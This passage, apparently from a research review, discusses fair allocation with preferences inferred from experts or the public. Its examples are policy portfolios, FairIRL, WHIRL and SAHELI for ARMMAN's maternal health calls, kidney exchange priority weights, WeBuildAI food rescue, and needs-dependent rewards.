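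| Task | Policies in portfolio | Algorithm | Random values of $p$ | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief | 1 | 0.706 | 0.647 | 0.534 |
| | 3 | 0.937 | 0.892 | 0.591 |
| | 5 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.627 |
| Health calls | 1 | 0.924 | 0.716 | 0.479 |
| | 3 | 0.982 | 0.929 | 0.589 |
| | 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.667 |
| Taxi | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| | 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

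Each figure is the portfolio's quality at its worst value of $p$. Adding policies did not always help. The taxi portfolio's quality fell to 0.87 with eight policies, below the target of 0.9. Kim and colleagues attribute this to randomness in training, since the guarantee assumes that the solver finds the true optimum.

The searches also take many solver runs. The best portfolios needed 62 runs for disaster relief, 69 for health calls and 144 for the taxi. A heuristic that needs fewer runs trains one policy at a very low $p$ and one at $p=1$, then repeatedly splits the interval that looks worst. With one run per policy, it reached 0.92, 0.99 and 0.92 with portfolios of the same sizes.

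The heuristic's first policy is chosen for a very low $p$, which is almost maximin, so it gives an idea of how much average return is lost by protecting the worst-off. On its own, that policy had a quality of 0.94 for health calls, 0.885 for disaster relief and 0.66 for the taxi. Since the range of $p$ includes the plain average, the policy's average return was below the best by at most 6% in the first task, about 12% in the second and 34% in the third. These percentages are relative to a fixed set of previously trained policies, and better policies might change them. Still, they suggest that the choice of welfare function matters less to a panel deciding on health calls than to one deciding on taxi routes.

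With a portfolio, people make the final choice and can first see how each policy affects each group. In their work on sets of fair policies, Siddique and colleagues go further and train a single network that produces a fair policy for any weights the user enters. In both cases someone has to choose, and a panel could do so using any of the rules in this report.

### Inferring an expert's own idea of fairness

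An expert who allocates something may already be balancing fairness against other aims. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to recover that balance from yes-or-no decisions about people, such as university admissions. A simple version of their reward is

$$r=w_1\,(\text{accuracy})-w_2\,(\text{gap in approval rates})-w_3\,(\text{gap among the qualified})$$

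where the first gap compares the shares of two groups that the expert approves, and the second compares only the people who deserved approval. The full version has 12 features.

FairIRL adapts Abbeel and Ng's algorithm by replacing policies with decision rules. The gaps are absolute values, which a linear programme can't handle directly, so the method represents each one with two linear constraints.

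The dataset contains the true outcomes, but the expert had to decide without them. A learner with access to them could be perfectly accurate, so it would treat all the expert's errors as deliberate. Blandin and Kash therefore require the learned rule to make the same decision whatever the true outcome.

The experts were four algorithms with known aims, each run in 25 trials on census income data with race as the protected attribute. The learned weights were easy to interpret when the features included the algorithm's aim. The algorithm that equalises approval rates got a prominent weight on the gap in those rates, and the one that equalises approval among the qualified got a high weight on the gap in approval rates among qualified people. The weights showed no distinct pattern for an algorithm that limits each group's prediction error, which no feature measures directly.

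Blandin and Kash compared FairIRL with behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's decisions without inferring a reason for them. FairIRL matched three of the four experts more closely on new data. It also did better than cloning when the weights were learned in Massachusetts and applied in Mississippi, where incomes are much lower. Blandin and Kash then used weights learned from the income data to produce decision rules for Boston housing data, and these rules behaved much like the two experts with explicit aims. Cloning can't make this transfer because the two datasets describe different things.

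The experiments do not include human experts, whose aims nobody knows in advance. The weights are not unique. For example, a group's approval rate and rejection rate add up to 1, so raising the weights on both by the same amount changes nothing. Blandin and Kash acknowledge that if the expert is biased, the method may learn the bias as a preference.

FairIRL also learns from one expert at a time. If two experts on a panel care only about accuracy and a third cares about the gap between groups, adding up their preferences can lead to a choice that ignores the third expert's concern for recipients, just as choosing plan A ignores expert 3.

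### What evenness costs, and how to measure it

Whether evenness reduces the total depends first on what the programme would do otherwise. If it would choose the policy with the highest total, any other policy can at best tie, and in the three-plan example moving from A to C costs 15%. If it would choose a dominated policy, it can gain on both counts. The lottery that comes from pooling the demonstrations is an example:

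| Policy | Average score | Lowest score | Gini index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Pooled: 2/3 A, 1/3 B | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 1/5 A, 4/5 C | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Maximin: 1/11 B, 10/11 C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |

Replacing the pooled policy with the one below it improves all four measures. In the warehouses, the sum had the highest total on the raw scales, but not necessarily on the table's rescaled ones. Max-quantile may have lowered the rescaled total, but the two published measures are not enough to tell.

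Which policy is best also depends on the measure. A has the highest average score, the mixture of A and C has the highest Nash welfare, and the maximin lottery has the highest minimum score. The Gini index is the same for that lottery and the coin toss, although every expert prefers the lottery. It is also better for the coin toss than for C, although C dominates the toss. An index that measures only the gaps between scores can improve when an expert's score falls, so it should never be the only measure.

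The same fault can do harm when the measure concerns recipients. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) warns that some methods make groups equal by lowering the qualifications of one or more groups. It treats the decision-maker's benefit, each group's level and the gap between groups as separate objectives. With suitable settings, its method is guaranteed not to harm a group in this way.

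Lorenz dominance avoids the fault without choosing a particular welfare function. It compares running totals of each policy's returns, added from lowest to highest. One policy Lorenz dominates another if its running total is never lower and is higher at least once. The totals are 0.5, 1.1 and 1.7 for plan C, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 for the coin toss, and 0, 0 and 1 for plan B. C therefore Lorenz dominates both, but Pareto dominates only the coin toss. C does not eliminate plan A, whose totals are 0, 1 and 2, because A's final total is higher. The test needs a common scale, since it treats the experts as interchangeable. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, used it to plan transport in Xi'an and Amsterdam, and found that it scaled better than common alternatives when there were many objectives.

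A panel could also choose the measures itself. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) lets users select and weight several measures, then ranks the possible compromise rules by their combined score. This makes the choice of measures visible, but the panel would also have to combine its members' weights, since expert 1 would presumably put her weight on the average and expert 3 on the lowest score.

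## Allocating health-worker calls, kidneys and donated food

Researchers have applied inferred preferences to three real allocation problems: which mothers a health programme in India should phone, which patients a kidney exchange should favour, and which charities should receive surplus food. For the kidney and food problems, they asked people to compare recipients in pairs. For the phone calls, they turned a manager's instructions into artificial demonstrations. They did not infer a reward from experts' observed behaviour in any of the three projects. Most of the reported effects come from simulations or replaying old records.

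### Health-worker calls

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers every week. Many stop listening, so health workers phone some of them, but there are far too few workers to call everyone. The software that picks whom to phone treats the problem as a restless bandit. Each mother is one arm, with her own small MDP whose state records whether she listened last week. The bandit is "restless" because mothers can start or stop listening even when nobody phones them.

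Finding the best call list for thousands of mothers is intractable, so planners usually rank them by a number called the Whittle index. Suppose the programme received a payment for every week in which it left a particular mother alone. Her index is the smallest payment at which phoning her and leaving her alone are equally good. For a planner who looks only one week ahead, it is

$$W=\gamma\,(p_{\text{call}}-p_{\text{no call}})\,(R_{\text{listening}}-R_{\text{not listening}})$$

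where $p_{\text{call}}$ and $p_{\text{no call}}$ are her chances of listening next week with and without a call. Each week the programme phones the mothers with the highest indices.

ARMMAN's system gave every mother a reward of 1 for listening and 0 for not listening. The index then depends only on how much a call changes her listening, so the policy resembles plan A. Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, learned from interviews at ARMMAN that mothers at very different levels of risk were getting similar priority. Their method, WHIRL, lets a public-health expert change the rewards without having to write them:

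1. A manager of the calling service looks at who received calls over the past ten weeks and gives an instruction, such as "Move interventions from risk groups 0,1 to 2,3".
2. An algorithm goes back through the records and, week by week, reassigns calls at random from mothers in the first groups to mothers in the second. The edited records serve as the expert's demonstrations.
3. WHIRL fits a separate reward for each mother, so that a softened version of the Whittle rule would probably have produced the edited call lists.
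4. The manager sees a simulation of the coming weeks under the new rewards, and either approves them or gives another instruction.

Ordinary IRL cannot handle a problem of this size because $N$ mothers with two states each have $2^N$ joint states. The two standard methods that Jain and colleagues tried became unusable beyond six arms. The computation in each step of WHIRL grows only linearly with the number of mothers.

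The main test used 2021 records on 2,127 mothers in Mumbai, who shared 71 calls a week. ARMMAN's risk score gives one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone. When the instruction was to move calls from mothers scoring 0 or 1 to those scoring 2 or 3, the high-risk mothers got many more calls and listened to more messages in a simulation of the next ten weeks. Lower-risk mothers got fewer calls and listened less.

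Rewards written by hand spread the calls much less evenly than WHIRL did. Jain and colleagues gave low-risk mothers a reward of 0.3 whether or not they listened, which reduces their index to zero, and kept the high-risk mothers' rewards at 0 for not listening and 1 for listening. In the simulation, this left 388 of the 597 high-risk mothers with no chance of a call, compared with 7 under WHIRL. Ten weeks allow 710 calls, enough to reach all 597 once, but when the rewards are identical the calls go to the mothers who respond best. WHIRL can avoid this by giving a larger reward to mothers who respond less. The manager had not asked for an even spread within the high-risk group. That spread probably arose because the algorithm reassigns calls at random.

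Other instructions show how much the choice of target group matters:

| Mothers favoured by the instruction | Change in their calls | Change in their listening |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, moving at most 30 calls a week | +18% | +0.3% |
| Less educated | +25% | +0.4% |
| Without their own phone | +54% | +1% |
| Those whose listening a call changes most | +260% | +11% |

Relative to the increase in calls, listening rose about two and a half times as much in the last row as in the others, although the groups may have started from different numbers of calls. The choice between plans A and B involves the same trade-off. Calling mothers who respond well produces more listening, but ARMMAN believes that high-risk mothers have more to gain from each message they hear.

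Each WHIRL experiment followed one instruction at a time, and none combined the preferences of several experts. Jain and colleagues expect managers in different Indian states to give different feedback and propose testing with more of them, but they don't say what to do if two managers share one pool of calls. They also say that more work is needed before deployment.

### From typed requests to the system in use

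A single request can contain conflicting goals. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) studies requests such as "prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". A language model writes 20 candidate reward functions as computer code, and a simulator scores each one by its percentage improvement for each group over the current policy. A welfare function chosen by the user (the sum, Nash welfare or the minimum) then selects one candidate. Using percentages removes differences in scale between rewards, but it also makes a few extra calls look like a large gain for a group that currently gets very little.

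If every score is within a factor $\alpha$ of the truth, the selected reward achieves at least $\alpha^2$ of the best available welfare. For $\alpha=0.9$, that is 81%. The tests simulated 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week. The listening histories were real, but the effects of calling were invented because real calls were too rare to estimate them well. All three welfare functions produced a higher total gain, and a higher gain for the less favoured group, than leaving the selection to the language model. The total gain differed greatly between the sum and the minimum, but the less favoured group's gain differed much less.

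The method also lets the user ask for no side effects on groups the request doesn't mention. When the researchers added this condition, the average shift in benefits among those groups fell from 0.316 to 0.099 on their measure, and the requested groups gained at least as much as before. A language model given the same condition in words cut the shift only from 0.302 to 0.276, and the requested groups no longer gained. In these experiments, the "voters" are parts of one person's request. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues say the method could easily handle requests from several users, but they leave that as an extension.

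*PRIORITY2REWARD* (Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that runs a similar search for health workers. A health worker types a preference, a language model looks for a matching reward, and the tool shows how the new policy would affect different demographic groups. The published demonstration simulates its use in a large Indian programme. Any such tool has to interpret vague wishes. For example, "prioritize older individuals" doesn't specify how old, or who should get lower priority as a result. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) addresses this by fine-tuning the language model on pairwise judgements so that it translates such wishes more reliably.

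The system in use, SAHELI, is simpler. It began scheduling ARMMAN's calls in April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026, *Decisions and Deployment*). Its reward is still 1 for a mother who listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds in a week and 0 otherwise. Nobody inferred this reward from an expert. *Decisions and Deployment* mentions steering by language model only among the research that followed from the project.

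SAHELI has been tested in randomised trials with real mothers. One trial split 9,000 mothers into three equal groups, two of which received 300 calls a week for six weeks. Engagement usually declines over time, and the group without calls lost 1,765 mother-weeks of listening relative to its starting level. A version of the system trained to make accurate predictions about each mother prevented 10% of that loss, compared with 31% for a version trained to produce good call lists.

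A later trial with more than 34,000 mothers measured health behaviour through 1,554 interviews, conducted by interviewers who did not know which group each mother was in. Mothers whom the system had selected and phoned scored 0.31 on whether they were still taking calcium after the birth, compared with 0.24 for similar mothers who had received no call ($p=0.04$). The difference for iron was in the same direction but could more easily be chance ($p=0.10$). These are good results for a reward that counts only listening, but the trial did not test whether a manager's priorities, learned through WHIRL, would have improved health more.

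### Kidney exchange

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney they can't use. In a kidney exchange, these patients swap donors. Suppose patient 2 could swap with either patient 1 or patient 3. Either swap gives two people a kidney, but only one can go ahead, so the exchange needs a way to break the tie. In the US national exchange, a committee sets the priorities.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, learned them from members of the public instead. They first asked 100 online workers which characteristics ought to matter. The most popular answers were age, aspects of health that people can control, and other aspects of health. Another 289 workers then compared eight fictional patients, judging each of the 28 possible pairs once. The researchers pooled all 8,092 answers and fitted one Bradley–Terry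 score to each patient profile:

| Profile | Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Skin cancer in remission | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 drink a month | No | 1.000 |
| 3 | 30 | 1 drink a month | Yes | 0.236 |
| 2 | 30 | 5 drinks a day | No | 0.103 |
| 5 | 70 | 1 drink a month | No | 0.070 |
| 4 | 30 | 5 drinks a day | Yes | 0.036 |
| 7 | 70 | 1 drink a month | Yes | 0.024 |
| 6 | 70 | 5 drinks a day | No | 0.011 |
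| 8 | 70 | 5 drinks a day | Yes | 0.003 |

Every respondent judged every pair once, so the weights follow the order of total wins. The matching algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the weights only to choose among matchings of that size. Freedman and colleagues limited the weights in this way because they had not asked respondents to compare different numbers of patients.

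In 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching, the exchange matched about 62% of patients with or without the weights. Without the weights, every profile had about the same chance of a match, but with them, patients with profile 1 were matched nearly twice as often as those with profile 8. Nearly all of this effect was among hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both. The weights therefore greatly reduced an older, heavy-drinking patient's chance of a match if the pair was hard to match, but only slightly otherwise.

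When Freedman and colleagues replaced the weights with evenly spaced numbers between 0.993 and 1, in the same order, the kidney exchange matched nearly the same patients. The size of the weights matters much less here than in a sum of experts' rewards, because the pooled weights only break ties.

A single set of weights almost always favours profile 1 over the others, although some respondents disagreed. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, used the same answers to keep this variation. The model gives a patient with features $x$ the value

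$$U=x\cdot\beta+\epsilon,\qquad \beta\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)$$

where $\beta$ holds one person's weights on age, drinking and cancer, and $\epsilon$ is random error. Fitting $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ requires keeping each respondent's 28 answers together, to separate unusual views from inconsistency. Whenever a new patient and donor enter the exchange, the algorithm draws a fresh $\beta$ from the distribution and uses it to value everyone who could receive that donor's kidney. The draw represents a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor's own opinion. As before, the algorithm never gives up a transplant to satisfy a preference.

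In 50 simulated runs, all the methods again matched about 62% of patients. Freedman measured the rank of each recipient's profile in the ranking drawn for that donor, where 1 is best and 8 is worst. The median of the average ranks was 3.24 for the new method, 3.66 for the single set of weights and 4.06 when all patients counted equally. This comparison favours the new method, because that method optimises the same drawn preferences that the measure uses.

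Each patient profile's chance of a match lay between its chances under equal weights and under the single set. Compared with the single set, less popular patients gained and the most popular ones lost some of their advantage, so minority opinions among the respondents helped the patients whom the majority ranked low. Equal weights treated patients most evenly but ignored the respondents' opinions.

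Some of this evenness comes from chance unrelated to anyone's view of the patients in question. In the tie between patients 1 and 3, leaving out the error terms and the rescaling of each person's scores, the first swap's advantage is

$$(x_1-x_3)\cdot\beta_2+x_2\cdot(\beta_1-\beta_3)$$

The first part compares the two competing patients. The second compares two random people's opinions of patient 2, who gets a kidney either way. The algorithm also adds the error term $\epsilon$ when it allocates kidneys, so it reproduces the respondents' inconsistency as well as their disagreements. Drawing one person for the whole tie and leaving out the error would remove both sources of noise while keeping the variation in values.

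No evidence from a working exchange supports either method. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights directly, because the online workers they surveyed may not represent the public and had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with cancer in remission. They recommend involving patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff, who might disagree in quite different ways.

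### Donated food

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to charities such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year building an allocation algorithm with people involved in the service.

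The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient charities, six volunteers (one of them a couple taking part together) and six donors. The people who eat the food did not take part, so employees of the charities spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally know little about how the service works and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. All but one participant were white, and the average household income of those who reported it was about $66,000.

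Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented charities should receive a donation. The charities differed in travel time, number of clients, the poverty, income and food access of their neighbourhood, and how recently and how often they had received food. For each participant, the system learned a linear reward from these answers, using a model like Bradley–Terry but with normally distributed noise. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rule and later chose between it and the learned model. Ten of them chose the learned model.

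The two methods could suggest different priorities for the same person. One staff member prioritized poverty and income when she wrote rules, but travel time when she compared charities, because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations. She chose the learned model as more realistic. An analyst who used only one method would have missed the conflict.

For every donation, each model ranks all the eligible charities, and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one of the participants who discussed the weighting thought a person's influence should depend on their role. Averaging their suggestions gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient charities, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each group's share was divided equally among its members, so one staff member had about five times the influence of one charity representative and eight times that of one donor. The participants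 chose the weights openly, but people who depend on the food might have divided the votes differently.

The system shows its top twelve choices to a dispatcher, who makes the final decision. To estimate its effect, the researchers replayed 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared the algorithm's choices with what the dispatchers had done:

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index across charities (0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
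| Share of donations to the half receiving least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Most donations to one charity | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the neighbourhood served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance, in miles | 6.15 | 5.5 |

More food went to poorer neighbourhoods and the journeys became shorter. Choosing charities at random would have spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured poorer areas. The charities that had received most under the old system would have received less. As in the simulated tasks, greater evenness need not reduce efficiency if the original allocation is bad. The dispatchers had tended to choose charities that they remembered helping recently.

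The replay may make the algorithm look better than it would be in practice. It accounted for opening hours and the types of food each charity handles, but a dispatcher might also have known that a charity was full that day or that no volunteer would make a particular trip. Lee and colleagues said their next step was to deploy the algorithm in the field. An undated *Current Projects* page from the University of Texas at Austin lists work with a food rescue organisation on ways to scale up the method, but gives no information about its effect on deliveries.

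All the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer. Staff discovered that they disagreed about which charities to favour, and that volunteers cared less about travel time than staff had assumed. One volunteer came to trust the organisation less because its staff gave little weight to the considerations that mattered most to her.

Lee and colleagues doubt that participants could manipulate the system, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. This argument is less convincing for the charities, whose characteristics change little from one donation to the next. A large pantry could favour large organisations in every comparison and expect to benefit repeatedly, although each charity representative has only 3% of the votes.

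A food-allocation system that did go into use relies on a fixed rule instead. Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma (2024, *Automating Food Drop*) built it for an Indiana programme that finds food banks for rejected truckloads of food, and it began operating in April 2024. The rule compares the food bank nearest the driver's starting point with the one nearest the destination and picks whichever has so far received less food per person served. The driver never travels more than three times the length of the shortest route that passes through a food bank. Going to the nearest food bank and back takes at most twice that length, and continuing to the destination adds at most the same length again. Mertzanidis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a lower multiple and still ensure any meaningful fairness between food banks.

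In simulations for Indiana, drivers went 12% further than necessary on average, and the amounts of food per person soon became nearly equal. This rule requires no survey or votes, but its designers decided that equal food per person should be the aim. The participants in Pittsburgh wanted poorer areas to receive more.

### Preferences that depend on past allocations

The Indiana rule depends on what each food bank has already received, whereas the kidney weights give a patient the same priority however many similar patients have already had a transplant. Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, tested whether people's priorities change as an allocation proceeds. They asked 33 online workers to imagine an epidemic with a scarce cure. Each worker compared 20 pairs of plans for giving the cure to different groups over three phases, and explained each choice.

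With fixed weights on the groups, their order of priority can never change. Chen and colleagues therefore use

$$R(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\min\{x_i,c_i\}$$

where $x_i$ is the share of group $i$ that has received the cure and $c_i$ is the share that the respondent considers sufficient. Suppose caregivers have a weight of 2 and a cap of 30%, and elderly people have a weight of 1 and no effective cap. Curing another 1% of caregivers counts for twice as much as curing another 1% of elderly people until 30% of caregivers have the cure, and for nothing afterwards. With fixed weights of 2 and 1, caregivers would keep their priority until the last one was cured.

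On average, the respondents put caregivers first when few people had the cure. As it spread, elderly people and those who had followed public-health advice became more important. Under the formula, a group's priority can only fall as more of its members receive the cure, so the inferred rewards would have shown a similar pattern anyway. The written explanations are better evidence, since some respondents justified a choice by citing how many people in a group were already cured. Chen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance with such a small sample.

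A reward can express these preferences if the state includes the relevant history. The features in *WeBuildAI* included the number of recent donations and the time since the last one, so a charity could lose priority after a delivery. Jain and colleagues tried a version of WHIRL whose state covers three weeks of listening instead of one. Each additional week doubles the number of states, so each mother has eight instead of two. The instruction was to favour mothers who had missed all three weeks or were close to doing so. In the simulation, fewer mothers ended up missing all three.

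Experts' preferences are also harder to combine when they depend on past allocations. Two experts might both put caregivers first, one until 30% have the cure and the other until 60%. A programme that compared their preferences only at the start would find no disagreement, but the experts would disagree once 30% had the cure. Chen and colleagues average their respondents' rewards only to summarise the data, and leave open how a planner should combine them.
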